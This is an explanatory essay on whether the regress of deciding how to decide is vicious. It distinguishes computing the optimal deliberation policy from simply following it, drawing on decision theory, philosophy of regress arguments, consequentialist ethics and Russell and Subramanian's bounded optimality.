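# Is the regress of deciding how to decide vicious? Computing the optimum and behaving optimally

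## The regress of deciding how to decide

The deliberation regress is a problem in the theory of rational choice. Thinking about a decision takes time and effort, so a rational agent seems to need a further decision about how much to think, and in what way. That decision also takes time and effort, so it seems to require another, and the series has no obvious end. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the regress refutes the view that rational agents optimise, or choose the best option open to them. Much of the dispute depends on the difference between calculating the best way to deliberate and deliberating in the best way without having calculated it.

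The statistician Leonard Savage described the difficulty in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of pi. The digits of pi follow from its definition, so anyone who knows the definition has, in principle, all the information needed to win. Savage pointed out that the standard theory of rational choice therefore requires the bettor to compute the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize. He thought this wasteful, and asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking or whether the attempt would end in paradox. The published article misprinted the passage, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces Savage's draft, in which he added that he was inclined to expect a paradox but could not demonstrate one.

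### Expected utility and the price of thought

The theory Savage had in mind is expected utility theory. It treats each option as a prospect, which is a list of possible consequences with a probability attached to each. Take a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. Its average payoff is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20, or €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the average falls to zero, and an agent who cares only about money should prefer the first bet. Utility generalises the idea beyond money: it is a number that represents how much the agent values a consequence. For a prospect *P* with consequences *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the expected utility is

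*V*(*P*) = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *p*ₙ*u*(*x*ₙ).

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions will rank prospects exactly as this formula does. The agent must be able to compare any two prospects. The comparisons must be transitive, so an agent who prefers *P* to *Q* and *Q* to *R* also prefers *P* to *R*. If *Q* lies between *P* and *R* in the ranking, some gamble between *P* and *R* must be exactly as good as *Q*. Mixing the same third prospect into both *P* and *Q*, in the same proportion, must not reverse the preference between them. Optimising here means picking an option with the highest expected utility.

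The formula has no term for the work of finding that option. Worse, its probabilities have to respect logic, so whatever follows from the agent's knowledge must have probability one, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience. The bettor is then not allowed to be unsure about the digit of pi, and so cannot ask whether it would be worth finding out.

One repair is to let agents be uncertain about matters that logic already settles. The statistician I. J. Good proposed imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but holds back some of the information. The bettor can then be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows. The economist Barton Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, modeled the uncertainty more directly. His agents can regard a logically impossible state of affairs as possible, and they discover the inconsistency and rule that state out by computing.

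Lipman illustrates this with an agent who can take either $100 or a sum that is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. Suppose she thinks the two answers equally likely and values each dollar the same. Without testing the number, both options are worth $100 to her. If she tests it first, she can take the $200 if it is not prime and the $100 if it is, for an average of $150. Testing is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than $50. The agent can weigh thinking like any other option, by its cost and expected benefit.

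An agent can also usually choose among several decision procedures, which are methods for getting from a problem to a choice. Some take much less time and computation than others. Herbert Simon, who founded the study of bounded rationality (how agents with limited information and computing power do and should decide), described a less demanding one called satisficing. David Thorstad's *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (2022) illustrates it with a person booking a conference hotel. She wants a room under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that qualifies. She may well miss an excellent room at $100 because it is six miles away, but she avoids comparing every hotel in the city. Satisficing is a deliberation policy, which is a rule that fixes what an agent thinks about, for how long, and when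 it acts, whether or not the agent is aware of following it.

### Saving for retirement, level by level

Once procedures count as options, we can ask which procedure to use just as we can ask which room to book. Thorstad builds the regress from a decision about how much to save for retirement this year.

He labels the base-level decision D0. It is a choice among ordinary actions, in this case how much money to save, rather than among ways of deliberating. A probabilistic model gives the effects of saving each amount. If the saver could see at a glance which amount had the highest expected utility, no further decision would be needed.

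She has to work out how much to set aside, which takes effort and draws on abilities she may not have. So Thorstad expands the problem to D1, which adds procedures for arriving at an amount. She might set aside a tenth of her salary as a rule of thumb, spend a weekend building a spreadsheet of her future income and expenses, or pay an adviser. The original options remain, since she can still name a figure without using any of these procedures. But D1 describes her situation better than D0 did, because it includes the choice between naming a figure and thinking about it, and the time, effort or money that each way of thinking takes.

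She could choose between the rule of thumb and the spreadsheet on the spot, or she could think about it first, perhaps by recalling how well her rules of thumb have worked before or by estimating how much a spreadsheet is likely to change the answer. This is metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason, and psychologists study a version of it called strategy selection. It also takes time, so D2 adds the various ways of choosing a procedure.

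D3 adds ways of choosing among those. The saver might spend an evening weighing the spreadsheet against the rule of thumb, then ask whether a quick guess about which method to use would have done just as well. The question sounds contrived by now, but we add D3 for the same reason we added D1, because the previous description left out something the agent could do that would take time or effort. The same reason supports adding D4 and every level after it.

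### The argument in premises

The example follows a pattern that does not depend on retirement or on money:

1. Deliberation is costly.
2. A rational agent takes the cost of deliberation into account when deciding how to deliberate.
3. Taking that cost into account is a further decision, and it is costly as well.
4. The demand in premise 2 applies to this further decision too, and to each one after it.
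5. A finite agent cannot meet an endless series of demands.

It follows that no finite agent is rational. Few people accept that conclusion. Critics of optimisation argue that some finite agents sometimes decide rationally, so one of the premises must be false. They reject premise 2, at least in the form that an optimising account of rationality gives it.

The first premise is the observation behind Savage's example. The second applies ordinary good sense about effort to thinking. A person who spends $50 worth of effort to win a $10 bet has made a mistake, even if the answer is correct. The saver's choice between a spreadsheet and a rule of thumb illustrates the third. To compare them, she needs to estimate how many hours the spreadsheet will take and how much improvement it will bring, and making those estimates also takes effort.

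Premise 4 turns a single problem into a series. Lipman defends it by asking why, if finding the best action takes too much computation, finding the best procedure would not also take too much. A theorist who assumes that an agent chooses her action imperfectly but her method perfectly seems to reintroduce unlimited rationality at the second level. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, states the point in terms of algorithms. Optimising means running an algorithm that uses resources, selecting that algorithm optimally means running another, and no such calculation automatically includes the resources it uses itself. The second calculation includes the resources used by the first, and the third includes those used by the second, but those used by the latest calculation are always left out.

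Premise 5 concerns the number of demands, not the size of the cost at any level. It is less clear exactly what a finite agent would fail to do, because "takes into account" in premise 2 could describe something the agent does, a reason the agent needs to have, or a feature of the theorist's description of the agent.

Savage suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act to be decided on would lead to an endless regression. Sidney Winter raised the problem in economics in 1975, observing that an optimisation that covers every cost, including its own, seems to involve the logical difficulties of self-reference. In philosophy, Holly Smith asked in *Deciding How to Decide* (1991) whether there is a regress problem at all. Han-Ti Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014), took the problem to be explaining what would make it rational to stop.

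### Acts, justifications and models

These writers do not all mean the same thing by the regress. It may be a series of decisions an agent makes, of justifications an agent needs, or of levels a theorist writes into a model. A reply that answers one version may not answer the others.

**Acts.** The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the classic statement of this version in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), in a passage that Mongin quotes at length. Ryle attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the idea that a performance is intelligent only because an earlier, inner act of planning steered it. Planning can also be silly or shrewd, so by the same reasoning shrewd planning must owe its shrewdness to an earlier act of planning to plan, and that act to one earlier still. Ryle concluded that the theory was absurd. The regress assumes the inheritance premise, that an act is rational only because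 a rational process selected it.

In this version of the regress, the saver's problem is getting started. Before she decides how much to save, she must choose a method for deciding, and before that she must choose how to choose a method. If every decision requires an earlier one, none can be first, and she never saves anything.

A regress of justifications can arise even without a regress of decisions. A saver might put aside a tenth of her salary without hesitation because her parents did. She performs a single act, with no series of decisions behind it, but we can still ask why it was rational to settle the matter that way. Perhaps the rule does nearly as well as a spreadsheet and takes no effort to apply. We can then ask why it was rational to rely on that comparison and look no further, and we can ask the same about each new answer.

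In Lin's formulation of the regress, every decision is made in some way, and one can always ask whether the agent considered enough alternatives or applied the right rule. People do stop asking after finitely many steps, but they might stop out of mere fatigue or habit, so we still need to explain why stopping there is rational. This version doesn't require the agent to have made the higher-order decisions, so pointing out that people manage to stop doesn't answer it. It also raises the question of whether the agent must be able to cite the justification, or whether facts about her circumstances can make her way of deciding rational without her knowing them.

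Lipman treats the regress as a series of models built by the economist, and he says explicitly that the agent does not think through an infinite sequence before acting. To predict what the agent will do, the economist must write down her options and how she perceives them. In the earlier choice between $100 and the sum that depends on a prime number, an agent who is unsure of the sum has ways of finding out, such as using a calculator or approximating the function, and the list of options has to include them. She may also be unsure whether her calculator can handle a number that long, so the list has to grow again to include buying a book of algorithms or learning a new programming language. Lipman asks whether this process ever arrives at a model that contains all the agent's uncertainty about her options and every means she has of reducing it.

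Thorstad's hierarchy is also of this kind. It describes the problem a saver faces, and he notes that she need not think of it that way herself. Her problem may have no complete description, because every description leaves out a level. Some theorists treat the limit of the infinite hierarchy as the true problem, but they must then prove that the limit contains a rational option. And the higher the hierarchy goes, the less it resembles a problem that a person with limited powers faces, since each level is much harder to solve than the last and soon adds little benefit. None of these difficulties comes from her running out of time. Thorstad therefore asks that a solution identify which problem bounded agents face, show that a rational action typically exists in that problem, and make it plausible that they face it.

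Mongin points out that "optimise" can be a principle for an agent to apply or a principle for a theorist, who undertakes to find an optimising description of any act that seems rational. A defender of optimisation who concedes that nobody could carry out the endless calculations may still adopt the second principle and keep the mathematics. Mongin thinks that the regress, properly formulated, is a problem for the second principle too.

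## What would make the regress vicious

An infinite regress is a series with a first member but no last one, in which each member leads to the next. Showing that optimisation leads to such a series does not refute optimisation, because many sound theories also lead to one. For example, if it is true that snow is white, then it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on without end. Nobody has given up the idea of truth because of this regress, and Gratton (1997) notes in *What is an Infinite Regress Argument?* that people do not generally use it to prove anything.

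The *Homunculus Fallacy* entry in Logically Fallacious, an online guide to bad arguments, describes a regress that does refute a theory. The theory says that we see because a little man in the brain watches a film that the eyes project. But the little man has to see the film, so he needs a smaller man in his own brain, and so on. Adding more men doesn't explain how seeing works, because each of them has to see, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

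Both series are infinite, so something other than length must separate them, possibly what they contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two principles with the same structure. If every natural number has a successor, there are infinitely many numbers, which everyone already believed. If every event has an earlier event as its cause, there are infinitely many past events, which is harder to accept because physics gives us reason to think time began with the Big Bang.

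Gratton finds the same parts in most regress arguments. A general statement generates the series, a particular statement starts it, and the series has some consequence that we have reason to reject. Critics often leave out the consequence and say only that the regress is infinite.

The general statement must also apply at every level. Gratton illustrates this with a map half as wide as the United States. Such a map would be a landmark, so it would have to appear on itself, and the map on the map would have to contain another. Each map is smaller than the last, so the series stops when one is too small to count as a landmark. The deliberation regress would stop in the same way if, at some level, choosing how to choose used only negligible resources.

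### Four charges

Suppose that it doesn't stop. A critic of optimisation could then bring any of four charges:

- Nobody can complete the series.
- Its recommendations never settle, because each new level may overturn the advice of the level below.
- The explanation repeats the problem it was meant to solve, as the little man does.
- Each member depends for its status on the next, so none of them ever gets it.

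A charge can be serious against one version of the regress (acts, justifications or models) and miss the others.

| Charge | Acts | Justifications | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can complete it | Strong, if decisions take a minimum time or must wait for higher ones | Weak, unless the agent must go through the reasons | Weak, because one rule can define every level |
| Its advice never settles | Weak, unless the agent works through the levels | Strong, if each new reason overturns the last verdict | Strong, wherever the advice keeps changing |
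| It repeats the problem | Strong against a general theory of intelligent action | Strong against a general theory, weak against a defence of one procedure | Strong against a claim to have counted every cost |
| Each member depends on the next | Strong, if the inheritance premise is true | Strong, if a reason counts only when another backs it | Weak, because a model can improve on the last one whatever comes after |

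### Ryle's argument and Mongin's rebuttal

Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, took the "intellectualist legend" to require that people consider a suitable rule before they act. A chef would have to recite the recipe to himself before cooking, and a chess player would have to run over the relevant tactics before each move. Ryle's simpler objections to this were that witty people make good jokes but cannot say what rules they follow, and that people avoided fallacies before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning.

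Ryle's crucial objection to the intellectualist legend, the view that intelligent action requires prior intelligent thought, is that it leads to a regress of planning to plan. A man about to rescue a swimmer might think of a recipe or a rule of logic, which would be irrelevant. If he sensibly thinks of something relevant, the legend implies that he must first have thought sensibly about what would be relevant. Applying a rule raises the same difficulty. Rules are general and don't cover every detail of a situation, so a soldier who endorses all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy may still be a poor general.

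Gratton explains why the regress would be fatal to the legend. If an intelligent act must come before every intelligent act, anyone who acts intelligently must already have performed infinitely many of them. Nobody can do that, yet people do act intelligently, so the legend is false. Gratton adds the premise that nobody can perform infinitely many acts. Ryle, in his summing up, moves straight from the regress being infinite to the theory being absurd.

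Mongin argues against that move. He points out that theories of rational choice generally describe a choice as the result of prior planning, so the argument would rule out satisficing as well as optimising. He also cites two ideas from game theory that generate endless series but that nobody considers absurd.

Common knowledge is one example of an infinite regress with a finite equivalent. The rules of a game are common knowledge if each player knows them, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know that she knows them, and so on. No finite part of this list captures the whole idea, but the full list is equivalent to the players being in a situation that guarantees what the rules are and that none of them can be in without everyone knowing it. Reading the rules aloud at the table normally creates such a situation.

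The other is rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some strategy of the opponent's, which is itself a best reply to some strategy of the first player's, and so on. Suppose Ann and Ben each put down a coin, and Ann wins if the coins match while Ben wins if they differ. Heads is Ann's best reply to heads, heads is Ben's best reply to tails, tails is Ann's best reply to tails, and tails is Ben's best reply to heads, which returns us to the start. Instead of following this loop forever, we can say that each player has a set of strategies, each of which is a best reply to some strategy in the other player's set.

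Mongin's examples refute the principle that any theory with an infinite regress is absurd, but they don't refute all of Ryle's argument. A page before the passage that Mongin quotes, Ryle objects that if an intelligent operation always had to come first, nobody could ever "break into the circle". This objection is about order in time. On the intellectualist legend, the planning has to happen before the act. Game theory's two series have no such order, and Ann can put down her coin without first working through Ben's reasoning about heads.

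### Infinitely many decisions in two hours

Taking time does not by itself make an infinite series impossible to finish. Suppose the saver from the retirement example needs an hour to settle on an amount, half an hour to choose a method for doing so, and a quarter of an hour to choose how to choose the method. If each level takes half as long as the one below, the first *n* levels take

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ hours.

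If the first level takes an hour and each later level takes half as long as the one before, ten levels take about seven seconds less than two hours, and the whole infinite series takes exactly two hours. Mongin gives this reply to people who say that nobody can get through infinitely many stages of thought. A single stage might take very little time, and he recalls that converging series also dealt with the ancient paradoxes about the impossibility of motion.

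If no decision can take less than one second, the halving has to stop before the thirteenth decision, which would need to take about 0.9 seconds. At most 7,200 decisions fit into two hours, and an infinite series would last forever. Even without a minimum, the times have to shrink fast enough. If the levels took 1 hour, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the saver would pass the two-hour mark at the fourth level, and the total would grow without limit.

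Human thought takes time, and the halving assumption is generous, since the levels in Thorstad's hierarchy get harder as they go up. The charge that the regress is vicious is therefore strong for people, but it depends on how fast they think, because an infinite number of levels would not by itself prevent a decision.

There is a further difficulty if the higher decision must come first. Suppose the saver spends the hour from one o'clock to two choosing an amount, the half hour before that choosing her method, the quarter hour before that choosing how to choose the method, and so on. Every decision in the series falls after noon, but none is the first, because each has another before it. She has made no decisions at noon and infinitely many by five past twelve. So there is no answer to the question of what she should do to get started.

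This doesn't make starting logically impossible, though Ryle thought it did. Graham Priest, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, imagines an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active only if the one before it makes it so. They could all be active or all be passive without contradiction, but nothing in the row explains why they are one rather than the other. Similarly, the saver could without contradiction have been deciding ever since noon, with each decision steered by an earlier one, but we would have no account of why she is deciding at all. If each decision takes at least one second, the series is impossible for her, because it would have to stretch back before she was born.

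The saver's regress differs from that of a runner, who must cover half the track before the whole, a quarter before the half, and an eighth before the quarter. The runner still sets off without trouble because he makes one continuous movement, which we divide up afterwards. The saver's decisions are separate, because each has to produce a method for the next one to use.

None of this is much of a problem for a series of justifications. If a rule of thumb is good because it comes close to the spreadsheet's answer, it was good before she thought about it, and its being good takes no time. The problem returns only if she must have gone through the reasons herself, because going through them is an act. It is even less of a problem for a series of models, because a theorist can define every level of Thorstad's hierarchy with one rule, just as we define the natural numbers without counting them.

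### Advice that keeps changing

Mongin's own test for a vicious regress depends on what each level recommends, not on time. A regress of decisions is harmless if every level above some point recommends the same decision, and vicious otherwise.

Suppose we calculate, level by level, how much the saver would set aside if she followed that level's advice. If the answer is $6,000 at the first level and $5,000 at every level after that, the regress is harmless, and she can ignore everything above the second level. If the answers keep alternating between $6,000 and $5,000, the regress is vicious. A series such as $5,000, $5,500, $5,750, $5,875 and so on is less clear. It approaches $6,000 without ever repeating an amount, but the changes soon come to less than a cent. Mongin considers counting such a series as convergent too, but finds this definition less plausible for decisions.

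Mongin's test does not depend on whether anyone could complete the series. Suppose the saver worked up through the levels, taking half as long over each as over the one before, and the advice alternated. She would consider every level in a finite time and still not know how much to save. If instead every level recommended the rule of thumb, but she had to make each higher decision first, the advice would be settled but she would have no decision to start with. The test therefore doesn't cover everything that matters about a regress of acts.

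It works better for models, which a theorist builds to find out what the agent should do. If every improvement in the description reverses the recommendation, the theorist has no recommendation to give, however well each description fits. The same could happen to justifications if each new reason showed that the previous verdict was mistaken. An agent who never looks beyond the first level may not notice this, but she may still lack a good reason for what she does.

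Whether the advice settles depends on the costs and benefits in the particular case. Mongin infers that a regress argument can't refute a whole class of theories at once, as Ryle hoped it could, or even every application of one theory. He then builds a formal model of a firm in which, under certain assumptions about cost, the advice never settles.

### Explaining rationality by more rationality

The little man fails because seeing turns up again inside the explanation of seeing. Does rationality turn up inside the explanation of rational choice?

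Bliss (2013), in *Viciousness and the Structure of Reality*, argues that a regress is vicious when it leaves unexplained what we set out to explain, so the same series can be vicious for one purpose and benign for another. Her own example is a chain of things, each of which exists because of the next. The chain explains why each thing in it exists, but adding more things won't explain why anything exists at all.

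Learning that a rule of thumb does nearly as well as the spreadsheet helps explain why it was rational for the saver to use it, even if further questions remain. But if we ask what makes any way of deciding rational, and the answer is that it was chosen rationally, the answer relies on the notion we asked about. The intellectualist legend has this fault because it tries to explain what intelligence in action consists in by appealing to intelligent planning.

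An optimising theory need not make the regress vicious. It can define a rational choice as one with the highest expected utility, which is a definition in terms of probabilities and utilities, not rationality. The theory would explain rationality by appeal to rationality only if it added that a rational process must have picked out the best option.

Each of the theorist's models leaves out the cost of the latest calculation. This is a failure if the aim was to count every cost of deciding. If the aim was to describe the saver's situation better than a model in which thinking has no cost, the second model in the series already does so.

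### Borrowed rationality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a story about borrowed sugar to explain why some philosophers distrust endless chains of dependence. Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on. If the chain ends, Anne's sugar came from the last person, who is now a bag short. If it never ends, Anne has a bag of sugar and nobody has lost one. Now suppose the saver's choice is rational only if her choice of method was, and that choice was rational only if an earlier one was, and so on without end. Her rationality then seems to have no source.

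Maurin (2007) argues in *Infinite Regress* that this is the only interesting sense in which a regress can be vicious, and that whether a regress is vicious depends on the direction of dependence between its steps. In the regress about truth, the higher steps depend on the lower ones. Given that snow is white, it follows that it is true that snow is white, and so on. In a vicious regress, the first step needs the second, which needs the third. On her view, performing infinitely many tasks is a separate problem, and a regress that leads to it is only a symptom.

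By Maurin's test, the regress is harmless if saving $5,000 is rational because it has the highest expected utility. There are further facts about the best way of arriving at that figure, and the best way of choosing that way, but the rationality of saving $5,000 doesn't depend on them, just as a statement's truth doesn't depend on its being true that it is true. If the inheritance premise is correct, the regress is vicious, because the saver's choice can't be rational unless she first chose her method rationally, and before that chose rationally how to choose a method, and so on without end.

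The philosopher Bob Hale distinguished explanations that rely on the property being explained from those that merely cite something that has it. Suppose a sensible comparison persuaded the saver to trust her rule of thumb. If the rule is good because it comes close to the best answer, it would have come just as close had the comparison been careless. We can still ask whether the comparison was sensible, but the answer has no bearing on whether the rule is good. Some epistemologists defend endless chains of reasons in a similar way.

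The charge of viciousness is strongest when a standard applies only to people who accept it. Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, considers someone who is unsure which moral theory is correct. She might follow the theory she finds most probable, or choose the option with the greatest total probability of being permissible. If these rules apply to her only when she believes them, she needs a further rule to handle her doubts about them, and another to handle her doubts about that one. If she is unsure at every level, no rule can guide her. Tarsney concludes that at least one rule must apply to people whatever they believe about it.

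Models do not depend on one another in this way. Adding the spreadsheet and the adviser improves the description of the saver's options, even if nobody ever builds a third model.

Ryle responded by rejecting the inheritance premise. What makes operations sensible, he wrote, is "not their parentage but their procedure". He did not think a good result was enough, however. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a trained seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call either intelligent, because they satisfy standards without applying them. A person who applies a standard watches for mistakes, corrects them, and builds on what worked. Ryle held that she can do this while acting, without first considering the standard.

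## Computing the best way to deliberate, and simply having it

Someone who thinks that rational agents optimise can agree with Ryle that a procedure's origin doesn't make it sensible. On this view, a deliberation policy is good if it brings high utility after we subtract the utility lost to thinking. A policy can be good in this sense even if the agent never worked out that it is, as a small example shows.

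### Two boxes

An agent repeatedly chooses between two boxes. Box A always holds $10. Each time, Box B is equally likely to hold nothing or $24. She can look inside B before choosing, which takes $3 worth of her time. Looking represents any way of finding out more before acting.

If she never looks, she should take B, which is worth $12 on average. If she always looks, she takes the $24 when it is there and falls back on A when it isn't, so she averages

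½ × 24 + ½ × 10 − 3 = $14.

Suppose she looks out of habit and has never done this sum. She still averages $14. Another agent calculates each time whether looking is worthwhile, which takes $1 worth of effort. The second agent correctly decides to look and averages $13, less than the habitual looker, even though she understands the situation better.

She could also calculate whether to do that calculation, and so on up, at a cost of $1 per level. An agent who works through *n* levels and then looks averages 14 − *n* dollars. With two levels she averages $12, the same as someone who never looks, and with three she averages $11. If she calculated accurately at the second level, she would learn that she should skip the first and just look. If she then did so, she would average $13 instead of $14, because learning this by calculating would already have cost her $1.

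To put the distinction exactly, let *V*(*π*) be the average payoff from following a deliberation policy *π* in a given environment, after all costs, including the cost of thinking. A policy *π*\* is optimal if

*V*(*π*\*) ≥ *V*(*π*) for every policy *π* that the agent could follow.

Whether a policy is optimal depends on the policy, its rivals, the environment and the costs, not on how the agent came to have it. An agent behaves optimally if she follows the optimal policy, *π*\*. She computes the optimum if she calculates which policy is best and adopts it for that reason, which is a fact about her history or what goes on inside her.

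The habitual looker behaves optimally without computing the optimum. The calculator correctly works out that looking is best, but she calculates before every look, which is worse than just looking. An agent can compute the optimum and then behave optimally if she calculates once and remembers the answer. Over 100 choices, the single calculation lowers her average by one cent, to $13.99. From the second choice on, she behaves just like someone who copied the habit from her mother or found it by luck.

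### Standards and methods in ethics

Moral philosophers drew much the same distinction in reply to much the same objection. Act-utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if and only if no alternative would do more good. Critics complained that nobody could follow it, because working out the consequences of every option takes too long or never ends. Bales (1971) replied in *Act-utilitarianism* that these critics fail to separate an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do.

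He sets out the regress in a Polish version of the paper, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973). A consistent act-utilitarian who can do either A or B has a third option, comparing the two, which she must then weigh against the others.

Act-utilitarians usually answered that people can rely on rules of thumb, such as keeping promises, when they have no time to think. The critics replied that people must still decide, in each case, whether to trust the rule or think the case through, which starts the regress again. Bales thinks both sides mistakenly assume that accepting the utilitarian standard means accepting one particular method of deciding, which is to estimate and compare consequences. Without that assumption, any method is a candidate, and the standard can be used to measure how well each one does.

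Bales compares this with physics. Someone in a burning building who stopped to calculate whether a jump would kill her might well die, but nobody concludes that Newton's laws are useless. This is a good reply to the objection that the standard must be false, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what to do now. Bales admits that he has no method for finding the best act in every case, and suggests looking at what has worked in similar situations.

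Railton (1984) named the two views in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. Subjective consequentialism is the view that whenever people face a choice, they should try to work out which act would do the most good and then try to perform it. Objective consequentialism is only the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living by the objective standard but not to any particular way of making decisions.

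Such a person sometimes has reasons not to calculate beyond saving time. Railton describes a timid employee who knows that he will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise, and a tightrope walker who must not reflect on the value of keeping his concentration. In the box example, thinking costs a fixed dollar and changes nothing else, whereas for the tightrope walker it changes what he can do.

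Railton also discusses the deliberation regress, which he calls a famous old conundrum. He answers that people can develop standing dispositions to give a decision more or less time, depending on how important it seems, how much information they have and how predictable their choice is. He thinks we all already have such dispositions.

The sophisticated consequentialist cultivates his dispositions because he believes they promote the good, so he has done some thinking about how to think. But the objective standard doesn't require this, and someone who acquired the same dispositions from her upbringing and acted the same way would meet it equally well. Railton imagines a demon who punishes humanity whenever people fail to think like Kantians. By the consequentialist standard, it would then be best to give up consequentialist reasoning altogether, perhaps even to erase it from human memory.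 In that world, nobody could follow the best policy while still calculating that it is best.

### Simon's two kinds of rationality

Herbert Simon drew a similar contrast in economics in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976). He called behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate to the agent's goals under the given conditions. His example is finding the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements. The answer depends on the requirements, the prices and what each food contains, not on how anyone finds it. He called behaviour procedurally rational when it is "the outcome of appropriate deliberation".

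Even if substantive rationality is behaving optimally, procedural rationality is not computing the optimum, because deliberation can be appropriate without including a calculation that it is. Simon cites research on expert chess players, who seldom consider as many as 100 branches of the tree of possible moves before choosing one, and who rely on a large stock of patterns in memory. This may be an excellent way to choose a move even if the player has never compared it with another. The regress starts only if we also require the player to have chosen her way of deliberating by appropriate deliberation.

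Simon's substantive standard can apply to the way someone chooses a diet as well as to the diet itself. Given her goals, her circumstances and the value of her time, some ways of choosing, or deliberation policies, do better than others. Here, "behaving optimally" means following a deliberation policy that meets the substantive standard. A person might do this and still miss the cheapest diet by a few cents, because finding it would take all weekend.

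Simon had good reason to treat the two levels separately. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities can easily define the best route, but there are more than 60 million billion possible routes, far too many to check. For problems like this, Simon wanted a theory of efficient procedures for finding good solutions. Such a theory ranks procedures by their results and the computation they require, and the ranking holds whether or not the salesman knows about it.

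A laboratory experiment that Simon describes shows how little thinking the best policy can require. People see a random sequence that is 70% X's and 30% O's and earn a reward for each symbol they predict correctly. Anyone who always says X will be right 70% of the time. Almost nobody does this. People look for a pattern and end up guessing X about as often as it appears, so their success rate is

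0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, or 58%.

The extra thought lowers the subjects' accuracy by 12 percentage points. But looking for a pattern would have helped if there had been one, and they couldn't be sure there wasn't. The sequence makes always saying X the best policy, so a person who said X every time out of boredom would do as well as a statistician.

### Russell's four agents

Artificial intelligence researchers have had to be more precise about this, because they have to decide what to build. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, distinguished four ideals:

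- A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed, and loses no time in working out which action that is.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually works out which action would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- A metalevel rational agent finds the best combination of a series of computations and an action that those computations select.
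- A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best, in its environment, on the machine it has.

The four ideals differ in what they optimise. Perfect rationality requires the best function *f* from observations to actions:

*f*\* = the *f* that maximises *V*(*f*, *E*),

where *V* is the average utility of the results in the set of environments *E*. This function may be one that no program can carry out in time. In tournament chess, for example, a player loses if the clock runs out, and a program that searches every line of play to the end will still be thinking when that happens. Bounded optimality restricts the choice to the programs *l* that a machine *M* can run:

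*l*\* = the *l* that maximises *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*).

Such a program must exist, since a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs. With eight megabytes, the number is 2 to the power of about 67 million. Few of these programs play legal chess, but at least one must have the best average result. Russell and Subramanian admit that they can't say which. Thorstad worried that an endless hierarchy of decision problems might have no rational option at its limit. That worry doesn't apply to a finite list of programs, because each program's score already accounts for the time it spends thinking at every level.

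Of the four ideals, metalevel rationality is the most exposed to the regress. I. J. Good proposed maximising expected utility with the costs of deliberation taken into account. Russell and Subramanian read this as picking the best possible deliberation for each decision. But picking it also takes computation, and deciding what to compute is often harder than the original problem. For a single decision, it is hard to see how an agent could justify anything less than the best series of computations. Russell and Subramanian therefore evaluate the whole program, which has to cope with an unlimited variety of situations. A program that picks its computations crudely but quickly may then do better than one that picks them perfectly.

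One of their theorems has the same structure as the box example. Suppose each procedure *i* takes time *t*ᵢ and leads to an action of average quality *q*ᵢ, and that each unit of time costs *c*. Then the best program simply runs the procedure with the highest value of

*q*ᵢ − *c* × *t*ᵢ.

With the boxes, taking B unopened scores 12 − 0 = 12, looking first scores 17 − 3 = 14, and calculating before looking scores 17 − 4 = 13. These numbers make looking first the best option, even if the agent doesn't know any of them. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and only some designs represent it inside the machine. Their example is a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters into bins. If it has a fixed time for each letter, the best program is the most accurate reading procedure that finishes in time, and a machine that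 runs only that procedure has no others to compare it with.

The designer does have something to compare, so a critic could say that the regress has moved from the machine to the designer, who must decide how long to look for a good program and how long to spend deciding that. These are real questions about how the designer should deliberate, but the machine's performance doesn't depend on the answers. The same program sorts letters equally well whether an engineer found it by a wasteful search or an elegant proof. We may badly want the proof so that we know the program is optimal, but the program is optimal whether or not anyone has proved it.

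### The best policy and the best act each time

Following the best policy sounds like the same thing as following a policy of picking the best act each time. For an agent whose thinking costs nothing, it is. The mathematician Richard Bellman's equation expresses the connection:

*V*(*s*) = the maximum, over all actions *a*, of *r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected value of *V*(*s*′).

Here *s* is the agent's current situation, *r* is the immediate reward and *s*′ is the situation that follows. The best policy picks a best action in every situation.

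Computing the best way to deliberate is different from simply having it when computation uses resources, as King (2025) points out in *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*. There may be no algorithm that always picks the best action. Even if there is one, which action is best may depend on how much computing the agent has already done. King's example uses a function that scrambles strings of digits and can't feasibly be reversed. The agent sees a scrambled string and has to guess how many times the letter *e* appears in the original, a random 512-bit string written in hexadecimal (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters *a* to *f*). The answer for King's string is 10, but no program can store the answers for more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so the best policy is to guess the average every time.

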